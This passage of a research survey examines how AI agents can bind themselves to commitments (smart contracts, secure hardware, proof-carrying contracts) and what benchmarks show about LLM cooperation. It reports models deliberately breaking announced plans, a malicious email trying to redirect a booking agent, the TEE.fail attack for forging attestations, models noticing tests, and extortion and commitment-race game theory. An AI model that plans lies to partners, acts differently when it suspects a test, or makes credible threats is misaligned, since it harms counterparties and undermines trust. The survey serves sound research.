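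AI agents can also bind themselves with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out their terms automatically. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) expect such software devices to be more useful to AI agents in the short term than devices that rely on social norms or physical action. They class commitment devices as infrastructure, meaning systems outside the agent that shape its dealings with others. In their analogy, training an agent is like teaching people to drive, and infrastructure is like putting up traffic lights. If A deploys a contract that pays B under certain conditions, B can read the contract before relying on it and doesn't have to understand A.

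A and B could use a smart contract to enforce the side payment from the previous section without a court. Each deposits 1.5 points' worth of money, and an agent that defects against a cooperator loses its deposit to the other. This works well if they are exchanging digital tokens on the same blockchain, because the contract can register the transfers directly. If they are exchanging crates of fruit, they need someone they both trust to report what arrived. Chan and colleagues see this as the main limitation of smart contracts, because many agreements depend on facts about the physical world that often have no reliable digital source.

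Like any penalty, the deposit must exceed the gain from cheating. Sun and colleagues note that most real systems rely on catching and penalising violations, since preventing them by design is technically harder. Penalties work poorly when a rare opportunity is worth far more than the fine. Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which someone exploited such an imbalance, causing a loss of $20 million.

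The agents also need to turn their agreement into code. Wyse and colleagues let language models negotiate contracts in a trading game. They found that contracts compiled into code led to better results than contracts in ordinary language, which another model had to interpret at every turn.

### Delegates and reputation

An agent can also bind itself by sending a delegate whose incentives differ from its own. If a company judges its manager only on staying in a market, regardless of profit, a rival has less reason to hope that a price war will drive the company out. This works only if the rival can check the manager's incentives, and checking an AI delegate may be no easier than checking the original agent. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for one negotiation and letting the other side watch the training. But carrying out the deal afterwards will probably take a more capable agent, which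 is harder to check.

In its research agenda on bargaining between AIs, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of subagents "bound to auditable instructions". Instructions are much easier to audit than weights, but they show only what the owner told the subagent to do. Chan and colleagues point out that language models don't follow instructions reliably. They also note that if a commitment depends on a change to an agent's weights, the user can get out of it by shutting the agent down. So the instructions need something else to enforce them, and the owner has to give up the ability to stop or replace the subagent.

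In repeated dealings, an agent keeps its word to avoid losing future business. Others can check its record, whatever its architecture. But if that future business is worth 10 points to the agent, it will keep a promise when cheating would gain it 5 points and break one when cheating would gain it 50. Until it has a chance to gain that much, its record looks the same as that of an agent that would never cheat. Leskelä thinks this is a serious problem if stakes rise over time, especially if one large betrayal could eliminate the other side and with it any future dealings. A commenter replied that agents could use the early period to arrange for important questions to be settled through many small interactions instead of a few large ones.

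Reputation also depends on a stable identity, because an agent can shed a bad record by returning under a new name. Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to be more prone than people to attacks that use many fake identities. Chan and colleagues propose tying each agent to a person or company, whom the other side could then sue. But the threat of a lawsuit makes the agent's promise reliable only to the extent that the person or company can control the agent.

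### Secure hardware

Several of these mechanisms would work better if an agent could prove which program it is running. Some processors can provide such proof with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that protects a program even from the operator of the machine. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one to let a developer prove that a safety filter had checked an agent's answer:

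1. The hardware loads the filter program and computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program.
2. The program runs the agent on the user's input, checks the result and produces an answer.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains this fingerprint and another one of the input and the answer.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the program's fingerprint with one computed from the published code.

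Jin and colleagues simulated 210 attacks that altered the filter, the signed statement or the answer, and the check detected all of them. Processing took 34% longer on average than on an ordinary machine. The computer cost 18.5 times as much to rent, though still only 19 cents an hour. Checking a statement took the user about 5 milliseconds.

An agent could use the same method to prove that a published bargaining program makes its decisions. It could even make promises that people can't, such as the promise to forget considered in *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025). A buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. The seller can safely show the idea to the buyer's agent if the agent examines it inside secure hardware that erases everything the agent learned unless the buyer pays.

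The hardware proves which program ran, but not that the program works well. The content filter that Jin and colleagues used missed 46% of unsafe material, and a dishonest developer can study its public code for ways around it. If the program is a neural network, B learns which network it is facing but still has to work out what that network will do. B may also have to check more than the network. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), a company that relies on an agent needs to verify the agent's model, any adapter that modifies the model, the agent's tools, and the other agents involved.

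Forgery is another weakness. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, using a device placed between a computer's memory and its processor. *Attestable Audit* (2026) reports that the attack can extract the signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, and whoever has the keys can forge statements. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of the company's protection.

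This matters for commitments because the party that would gain by cheating may also own the machine. The signed statement gives no evidence of whether the machine is in a protected place, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains. *Attestable Audit* therefore recommends a neutral host such as a cloud provider. Guarded data centres are safer because the attacker has to install the device on the machine itself, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). A neutral host doesn't remove the need to trust the manufacturer, however. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid statements for a fake machine. The two agents don't have to agree on one manufacturer, since *AI Identity* (2026) describes a protocol that lets secure areas on Intel and AMD hardware verify each other. Two companies may be willing to trust these firms and a large cloud provider,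 but two hostile governments may not.

Mathematical proofs that a network produced a given output would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they have been slow. In 2023, Sun and colleagues put the overhead at 10 to 20 times the normal running time for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

### Are promises easier to verify than threats?

Many of these mechanisms need some effort from the party that receives the commitment. Leskelä concludes that AI agents will find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. B has a reason to help verify a good deal that A offers, but would rather not hear about a threat from A. Human institutions have a similar bias, since no lawyer will draw up an enforceable contract that obliges a kidnapper to kill the hostages if the ransom isn't paid.

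The argument seems right about threats that A hasn't made yet, but weaker once A has made one. Suppose A demands 10 points and threatens to destroy 50 of B's, and B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has really bound itself. If B can't check, it loses 5 points on average by refusing and 10 by giving in, so it refuses. If B can check without losing points, it gives in only when the threat is real, and its average loss falls to 1, so it has a reason to look. But a real threat gets A the 10 points only if B looks, so A gains nothing by binding itself if it expects B never to look. Leskelä's asymmetry therefore protects B best if B can itself commit to not looking.

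Easier verification also weakens the asymmetry. If a check takes 5 milliseconds and needs no help from anyone, A can attach the proof to its demand. Financial penalties can bind A to threats as firmly as to promises, provided that the contract receives reliable information about what happened. For example, A could post a deposit that it loses unless it carries out an attack.

Third parties could restore some of the difference by refusing to serve extortionists. Leskelä hopes a central verifier would have rules against aggression, which most of the agents paying for it should want.

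She makes one exception, for simple mechanisms. A device that destroys something when a sensor trips, as in automated nuclear retaliation, is easy to understand without the other side's help. But such a device is no use for a complicated trade agreement, so agents with only crude ways to bind themselves may find threats easier to make than promises.

### What agents can bind today

AI agents can already commit to payments by placing money in escrow or in a smart contract. They can use secure hardware to bind themselves to a particular piece of code, as long as the other side trusts the hardware's manufacturer and host. They can also give control of their access to accounts, documents and tools to a system that blocks forbidden actions.

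*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) combines all three. In its main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agency's agent send the passport only to the consulate. The agency's agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. Before each action, the agent must prove that the action respects the contract, and a small program checks the proof. The agent can't supply a valid proof when it tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, or when a malicious email tells it to send the passport elsewhere, so neither action goes through.

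Ciliberto and colleagues prove, with a version of the proof in Lean, that the contract's limits hold for any agent, even a malicious one. The proof doesn't require inspecting the agent's weights, but it assumes that the Airlock works, that the agent has no other channel to the outside world, and that the contract's tools behave as described. Unlike a smart contract, the system can also govern actions that don't take place on a blockchain, such as hotel bookings. The design covers one agent under one contract, and they leave open how much time and computation agents would need to find the proofs in practice. A contract can also be written incorrectly, for example by requiring a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match.

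The Airlock can stop the agent from overspending, but it can't make the agent organise the trip. Only the fee gives the agency a reason to do that. The limits also apply only to actions that pass through the Airlock. A promise never to exploit B would have to cover situations that nobody has listed, including what A does elsewhere and what its successors do. Nobody knows how to write that promise as a condition a machine can check, or how to find it in a network's weights. An agent can support the promise with test results and a good record, but B still has to take a risk. So an agent can bind itself today to a particular division of money in escrow, but it can't prove that it would accept any fair division.

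## Do today's AI agents cooperate more when they can commit?

In most experiments, AI agents cooperate more when they can commit, as long as somebody else enforces the commitment. Language models that nearly always defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma usually cooperate once they can sign a contract or delegate to a mediator. When models only exchange promises, they break many of them, and the number depends as much on the game as on the model.

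### Contracts, mediators and repeated play compared

CoopEval is the benchmark in which Tewolde and colleagues tested the mechanisms they had analysed in theory. They used four games in which self-interest leads to a bad result for everyone:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as before.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers are equal, both players get that many points. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Naming 5 together yields 5 each, but a player who undercuts with 4 gets 6, and the same reasoning leads all the way down to 2 each.
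- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. If all contribute, each gets 1.5. But a contributor gets back only half of its own point, so each is better off keeping it.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing yields 10 each. If the partner keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0, so a cautious investor holds back and both end up with 4.

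The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points, and the actions had neutral labels such as A0 and A1. Every combination of models played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

Without any mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

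Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. Under repetition, the same players faced each other repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's record. A fuller version also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done. Unlike mediators and contracts, repetition and reputation don't bind anyone.

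The results below are average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
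| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Both binding mechanisms are ahead on average, but their lead over repetition varies by game. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts are only slightly better than playing repeatedly with the same partner, and in the trust game they are worse. Most of the advantage comes from the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. The public goods game has three players, which may partly explain its result. An agent that stops contributing in order to punish one free-rider also hurts the player who did contribute, while a contract can make only the free-rider pay.

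The poor results for reputation are surprising, because in theory all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. Giving agents more information about each other made the results worse. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma with reputation, the average payoff also fell from 1.54 to 1.32 when the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. A player with more future dealings to lose should cooperate more, so the models were evidently not just working out their best strategy. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators are easier to understand. A contract states how the payoffs change, whereas a player who sees a long record has to work out what it predicts. Tewolde also warns that the ranking is specific to these designs. The reputation system, for example, gave agents no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour.

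### Who writes the contract, and who signs it

The agents in CoopEval designed the contracts and mediators themselves. Each agent proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A contract set how many points a player would receive from the others, or give to them, for each action. It took effect only if every player signed. A mediator's plan set which action it would play for the players who delegated to it, depending on how many did.

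At least one proposal won every player's approval in 70% to 90% of cases, except for mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. All players then signed the winning contract at even higher rates. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B were less reliable about delegating to a mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". These failures to delegate explain much of the gap between mediators and contracts, because a mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates fails as soon as one player stays out.

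Most of the contracts were also well designed. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, probably because its two players have different roles, and most models wrote a working contract only half to two thirds of the time. But a group needs only one good proposal, so a model that can't write a good contract can still benefit from another model's.

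The benefits weren't shared equally. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138 on average, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. This result varied widely between repetitions.

Three repetitions are too few to rank the two, but Tewolde and colleagues did find that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A contract can raise the total payoff and still leave one party worse off than before.

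CoopEval doesn't include programs that read each other. Tewolde and colleagues call them a natural mechanism to add next, and cite *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), which tests language models in games of this kind.

### What happens when the most successful agents spread

People will probably copy the agents that earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of all six models and, over 1,000 steps, increasing the share of those that earned more against the current population. They left out reputation because its results don't break down into separate match-ups.

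Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 0.072 to 0.021. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, but it earned less than the models that exploited it, so it died out and most of the remaining cooperation disappeared. With a mechanism, selection favored cooperation instead, and the average rose to 0.992 for repetition, 1.000 for mediators and 0.999 for contracts. With mediators, for example, GPT-4o scored only 0.243 in the mixed population because it often failed to delegate, while Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85 in both versions. As the weaker players disappeared, the rest met partners who also delegated, and nearly every game ended in full cooperation.

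This is encouraging if you worry that competition will breed ruthless agents, but the models in the simulation don't learn. Only their shares change, based on payoffs from games they have already played. An agent trained specifically to exploit contracts might do better than any of these six, but the simulation didn't include one.

Agents also cooperated almost fully when they played repeatedly, without binding themselves. So if agents expect to deal with the same partners many times, and incompetent agents drop out, the ability to commit may add little in games as simple as these, though it matters more for agents that meet only once.

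### A board game with promises and contracts

Researchers experimented with contracts between AI agents before language models could negotiate them. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Haupt and colleagues (2024) worked with agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. According to Tewolde and colleagues, some contracts of this type rule out wasteful equilibria but can divide the gains very unequally. The agents in this line of work bargained only over a number in a contract whose form was fixed.

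Wyse and colleagues gave language models more freedom in CT-Bench, a two-player game on a four-by-four board. Each player tries to get from one corner to the opposite one. Moving onto a red square uses up a red chip and moving onto a blue square uses up a blue chip, but one player starts with two green chips and the rest red, and the other with two green chips and the rest blue. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for every chip it has left, but nothing if it doesn't get there.

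In the main version of the game, players can't hand over chips directly, but they can promise to pay for a certain number of the other's moves and then refuse when the time comes. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to honour 1% of these promises, Llama 4 Maverick 13%, GPT-4.1 23%, Qwen3-235B 39%, Llama 4 Scout 53% and Qwen3-30B 94%. Some of these failures weren't deliberate, because a player could run out of the chips it had promised.

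Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms. A coded contract lists particular squares and who will pay for them. The game transfers the chips automatically, and a player who can't pay scores 0. A contract in ordinary language covers the same sort of deal, but a separate model interprets the record of the negotiation. Under a points contract, a player promises the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal.

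The players accepted contracts 86% of the time on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted least often, at 67%. Coded contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

On boards where each player needed exactly two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract, and only 46% with a contract in ordinary language. Coverage doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of contract, since both covered about 1.3 squares per player. Each player needed two, so the players still had to make further deals during the game. Those with a contract in ordinary language proposed fewer than half as many, and when they rejected one, they usually cited the contract they already had. An incomplete agreement can therefore do harm if the parties treat it as complete.

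On the other boards of interest, which are asymmetric, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs help. Suppose Blue needs one red chip, and both can take a route of six moves. Without a deal, Red gets 70 points and Blue gets 0. If Red uses one of its chips to cover one of Blue's moves, Red gets 65 and Blue gets 75. Red has no selfish reason to do this, but if Blue also promises Red 10 of its points, Red gets 75 and Blue gets 65, so both do better than without a deal.

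The models hardly ever found deals like this. Without contracts, no model on any asymmetric board reached a result in which both players did better than they could have alone. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's, so Red was mostly helping without getting anything in return. Wyse and colleagues suggest the models failed to see how to use a strong position and fell back on even splits. In 49% of these coded contracts, both players agreed to cover the same number of squares.

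Points contracts produced harder bargains. On 39% of the asymmetric boards, only one player was promised any points. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it secured an average of 7.4 more points than it gave away. This resembles the bargaining problem from the theory. However, each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiment can't show how a tough negotiator would fare against a generous one. Every model except GPT-4.1 also played each board only once in each condition.

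### Promises that nobody enforces

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, looked more closely at what models do when their announcements aren't binding. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and acted after hearing all the announcements. The agents then rated how much they trusted each other, and these ratings fed into their next plans. Because each agent wrote its plan before making its announcement, Shi and colleagues could tell whether an agent that broke its word had intended to do so from the start.

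They tested three models in six games. In groups made up of a single model, the share of announcements that agents broke ranged very widely:

| | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| **GPT-5.2** | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 10.2% (tragedy of the commons) | 98.6% (El Farol bar) |

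In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that promises a lot and does little also hurts itself. In the diner's dilemma, the group splits a restaurant bill equally, which tempts everyone to order the expensive dish. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. In the tragedy of the commons, the players risk overfishing a lake. In the El Farol game, going to the bar is fun only if fewer than half the players turn up.

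So calling a model honest or dishonest in general makes little sense. A partner who saw Claude keep every announcement in one game would have been badly wrong to rely on it in another.

Most of the broken announcements were planned. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the breaks already appeared in the agent's private plan. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where only 4.5% did, so it seems to have changed its plan after hearing from the others. As Shi and colleagues point out, a written plan is only the model's own account of its intentions, and it may not reflect what produced the decision.

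Breaking your word isn't always selfish, either, so counting lies alone doesn't show how cooperative a model is. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then almost always ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points, nearly the 3 that full cooperation yields. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements about as often but ordered the expensive dish, and averaged 2.

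Some agents became more honest with experience. Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round of the diner's dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In the public goods game, Claude and GPT-5.2 both broke nearly all of their announcements at first, but less than 10% towards the end. GPT-5.2 became less honest in the volunteer's dilemma, where the share of announcements it broke rose from 10% to more than 30% within a few rounds. A falling rate doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation, because an agent can also become honest by announcing that it will defect.

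Mixed groups had a further problem because some models treated announcements as commitments and adjusted to them, while others treated announcements as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and were still there in the tenth. An enforced contract avoids this problem because it has the same effect on both sides, however each interprets a promise.

### Responding to someone else's commitment

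In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a friendly message tended to work better than a binding contract. They wrote 1,535 stories about risks from AI, each with the structure of a simple game. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or race ahead. They added a few sentences to the stories and checked how often six models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

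In the message version, the other side has privately said that it intends to cooperate. In the contract version, it has signed a legally binding agreement to cooperate. Contracts raised the share of best outcomes by only 3 percentage points, from 62%, the smallest gain of the five interventions tested. In Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

The wording of the contracts explains most of this. These contracts bind only the other side, and do so unconditionally, so the best selfish reply is to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and to go straight in Chicken. The models responded much as the theory predicts, and more strongly to a contract than to a message, which suggests that they distinguish between the two.

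The crashes are partly an artefact of the setup. Each player read that a contract bound the other to swerve, but neither read that it was bound itself, so both were free to go straight. If the contracts had been real, both would have had to swerve. The experiment therefore shows how models react to a rival's commitment, but very little about what happens when both sides are bound.

The most effective intervention was a mediator, with a gain of 31 points. This mediator only gives advice and cannot act for anyone, so defecting in a prisoner's dilemma still gives a higher payoff whatever it recommends. The models seem to have followed its advice because the story described it as respected and independent. The mediators in CoopEval, by contrast, work even if every player is selfish.

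### Familiar games and artificial settings

How much agents need commitments depends on how often they would cooperate anyway, which varies greatly with how the game is presented. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas that Cobben and colleagues presented as stories, but never when they showed it the same games as bare payoff tables. Grok 4.1 Fast, however, reached mutual cooperation in only 2% of the stories. Across the models, 91% of the results for bare tables were mutual defection. CoopEval also used bare payoffs and told agents to maximise points, so its baseline of almost no cooperation is probably too pessimistic for realistic settings, although companies may well give their agents similar instructions.

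The models can also recognise these games. CoopEval avoided the usual names, but in a sample of reasoning that Tewolde and colleagues print, Gemini immediately identifies the game as a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma". Cobben and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 could name the game behind 96.5% of their scenarios. In CoopEval the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or appears so often in training data. A model trained on many explanations of why contracts solve the prisoner's dilemma may still miss the chance to use one in a dispute over delivery dates. The missed deals in CT-Bench, a less familiar game, are consistent with this.

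A follow-up that Tewolde describes gives another reason to doubt how well the models understand what they are doing. The researchers told models how similar their decisions were to their partner's. In theory, high similarity can be a good reason to cooperate, and the models did cooperate more when the reported similarity was higher. But it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary.

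Models may behave better if they notice that they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had noticed, and found them in 0.34% of cases on average and in no more than 2% for any model. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. These experiments also didn't include any of the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which might be better both at using contracts and at recognising tests.

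### What a contract leaves out

In CoopEval and CT-Bench, the experimenters' software carried out every coded contract perfectly and at no cost. Everyone knew the payoffs, and nobody could dispute what had happened. Real agents would need escrow, secure hardware or a court, all of which have gaps. The experiments show that models will often use enforcement when it is free. They don't test whether agents would pay for it or look for ways around it.

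Even perfect enforcement can't help with something the contract doesn't cover. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) describe two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but if nobody can observe how hard they try, both may do the minimum. Huang and colleagues prove that self-interested agents then fall short of the best result under any contract available to them. The proof assumes that in some situations no available contract makes the best result an equilibrium, so its practical importance depends on how common those situations are. Experience with human contracts, such as hiring a builder, suggests that they are common.

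Their remedy is to build agents that care about the total payoff as well as their own. In simulations where language models share a limited resource, these agents earned more together and exhausted the resource less often than selfish ones under every type of contract that Huang and colleagues tried. Contracts helped too, but the ones the models negotiated were much worse than the best possible ones.

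In the prisoner's dilemma used here, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and the other agent gains 2. An agent will therefore cooperate without any contract if it values the other's points more than half as much as its own. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a selfish partner can exploit such an agent, so they call for ways to certify that an agent is cooperative.

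## Why might agents hurry to commit, and does haste worsen their choices?

An agent gains from making an unequal demand only if the other side learns of it while still free to adapt. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on an AI safety research forum, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this gives agents a reason to commit as early as they can, often before they know enough to commit wisely. He traces discussion of the problem back to 2009.

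### The argument for hurrying

Kokotajlo considers agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences and take no interest in how a situation arose. Such an agent doesn't care, for instance, whether somebody created its predicament on purpose in order to exploit it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent of this kind gives in to a credible threat whenever giving in costs it less than resisting.
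2. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not to retaliate.
3. When two such agents meet, the one that has already fixed its course does better, because the other adapts to it.
4. Each agent therefore gains by fixing its course before the other does. This includes agents that only want to be left alone, since they can protect themselves by committing beforehand to ignore threats.
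5. An agent that commits early knows less about the world and about the other agents than it would have known later.
6. Some agents will commit in ignorance of each other, and the result can be disastrous for all of them, as when both drivers in Chicken throw away their steering wheels.

Among people, reputation often prevents giving in to threats. Even a purely calculating child won't hand over its lunch money if that will bring the bully back every day. Kokotajlo thinks reputation protects agents less when the stakes of a single encounter are very high. Repeated dealings may not be enough either, since folk theorems allow some equilibria that are very bad for one side.

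Kokotajlo argues that the race to commit pushes agents to do so much sooner than they otherwise would, even though they will weigh the value of further thought. Being clever enough to see the danger may therefore not lead them to better commitments, because they might be less wise when they commit than they would later become. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The total prize grows each time someone continues, but each player would like to stop just before the other does. If both reason this through, the first player stops immediately and they give up nearly all of the prize.

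Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI agent could make a devastating lifelong commitment just by altering its code, which no human can do on a whim. Other agents might find its threats easier to believe and harder to punish. The AI agent may also not expect to meet other powerful agents later, and so have little reason to worry about looking weak. And people do sometimes fight ruinously, especially where no authority governs them.

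The first of these answers requires agents to bind themselves to a general policy of revenge, which they can't yet do. Kokotajlo called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and was not certain that the problem was big, though in 2020 he added that it was among the most important things to think about.

Much depends on step 1. Agents gain less by committing first if others refuse to adapt to demands they consider unfair, and some critics think rational agents would refuse.

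### What it means to be first

Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on when the other learns of its commitment, not on the clock. Suppose A binds itself on Monday to demanding 60% of some resource, and B, unaware of this, binds itself to the same demand on Friday. A gains nothing from acting four days earlier, because B didn't adapt. Now suppose that on Monday A reads B's program and works out that B will bind itself on Friday. If A settles for 40%, B has won the race although it acted later. In Kokotajlo's terms, each agent has its own subjective timeline, along which it learns about the other and makes choices. It can adapt each choice only to the commitments it has learned of by then.

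So knowing more can weaken your position in bargaining, because the other side may know that you have the information and expect you to act on it. In most other decisions, extra information can't hurt, since you can ignore it.

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people understand this. Players A and B each demanded part of 100 points, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. Before A made the first demand, B decided whether to look at it, and A was told what B had decided. If B is going to look, A can safely demand 99, because B's best response is to take the remaining point. If B refuses to look, B can't adapt to A's demand, and Poulsen and Roos expected both players to demand 50, the obvious split.

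At first, fewer than 40% of the B players refused to look. By the end of 15 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner, more than 85% refused. In another version, A didn't learn whether B had decided to look, so B's refusal couldn't affect A's demand. On average, only 18% of B players refused in that version. So people can learn that knowledge is sometimes a handicap, but not immediately.

The longer AI agent A spends predicting agent B, the more of B's commitments it may discover and adapt to, just as if it had observed them. A could avoid this by becoming an updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best before it received its information, even if another action now looks better. Kokotajlo compares this step to making many commitments at once, and thinks calculating agents have strong incentives to take it as soon as possible. But no real agent can work out all the implications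 of what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory and what other programs will do before it commits.

The pressure to commit quickly would be greatest in what Kokotajlo and others call acausal bargaining, where agents respond to predictions of each other without communicating. If others can predict your thoughts and act on them, you can't bluff, and they may respond to a line of reasoning before you have finished it. This remains speculative because it requires agents that predict each other far better than present systems can.

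Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless, soon after learning of the idea, and writes that he is now glad he couldn't bind himself to anything then. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Kokotajlo asks us to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made any threat credible.

### A timing game

A small game with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive to hurry can be. A and B have 100 units to divide. Each either commits now to a demand of 60, without knowing what the other is doing, or waits. If both wait, they agree on 50 each. If only one commits, the other finds out and takes the remaining 40. If both commit, their demands add up to 120, and neither gets anything:

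| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A waits** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If B waits, A gets 60 by committing and 50 by waiting. If B commits, A gets 0 by committing and 40 by waiting. So this is another game of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one agent commits and the other waits, but two identical agents that can't communicate have no way to decide which should wait.

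In the remaining equilibrium, each agent commits with the same probability *p*. For neither to have a reason to change, committing and waiting must have the same expected payoff:

60(1 − *p*) = 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.2. Each agent then expects 48, and they clash in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If neither could commit, each would get 50.

Expected losses grow quickly with the size of the demand. If committing means demanding 80, each agent commits with probability 0.6 and expects only 32, and they clash 36% of the time. Committing is more attractive with a demand of 80 than with a demand of 60 for two reasons. A lone committer gains 30 over the equal split instead of 10, and an agent that waits while the other commits gets 20 instead of 40, so it has less to lose by committing too. For any demand *d* between 50 and 100, each agent commits with probability (*d* − 50)/50.

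Nothing in this game keeps the demand at 60 or 80. A committer never loses by asking for more, because an agent that waits accepts whatever remains and two committers get nothing however moderate their demands. With a demand of 99, each agent would commit 98% of the time and expect about 2 units. This absurd result depends on the assumption that a waiting agent will accept 1 unit out of 100. If it sometimes refused offers that low, a very greedy demand would be a poor choice even against an agent that had waited.

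The game also leaves out anything the agents might learn by waiting, which is central to Kokotajlo's worry. Suppose that if both agents wait long enough, they discover a better arrangement worth 120 in total and get 60 each, but if either commits early, only the original 100 is available. Committing to a demand of 60 then gains an agent nothing. If the demand is 80, the prospect of learning something makes the agents commit less often, but each still does so half the time. They clash in a quarter of cases, and each expects 40 instead of the 60 it would get if both waited.

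### Assistants that commit fastest

A race to commit could also start without any agent reasoning that it should hurry. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, predicts that many companies will offer assistants that differ in how well they can commit. An assistant that commits credibly is more likely to get its way, so those that commit "the *fastest* and the *hardest*" will be the most successful from their users' point of view. The report calls this an opportunity for an "arms race" in commitments.

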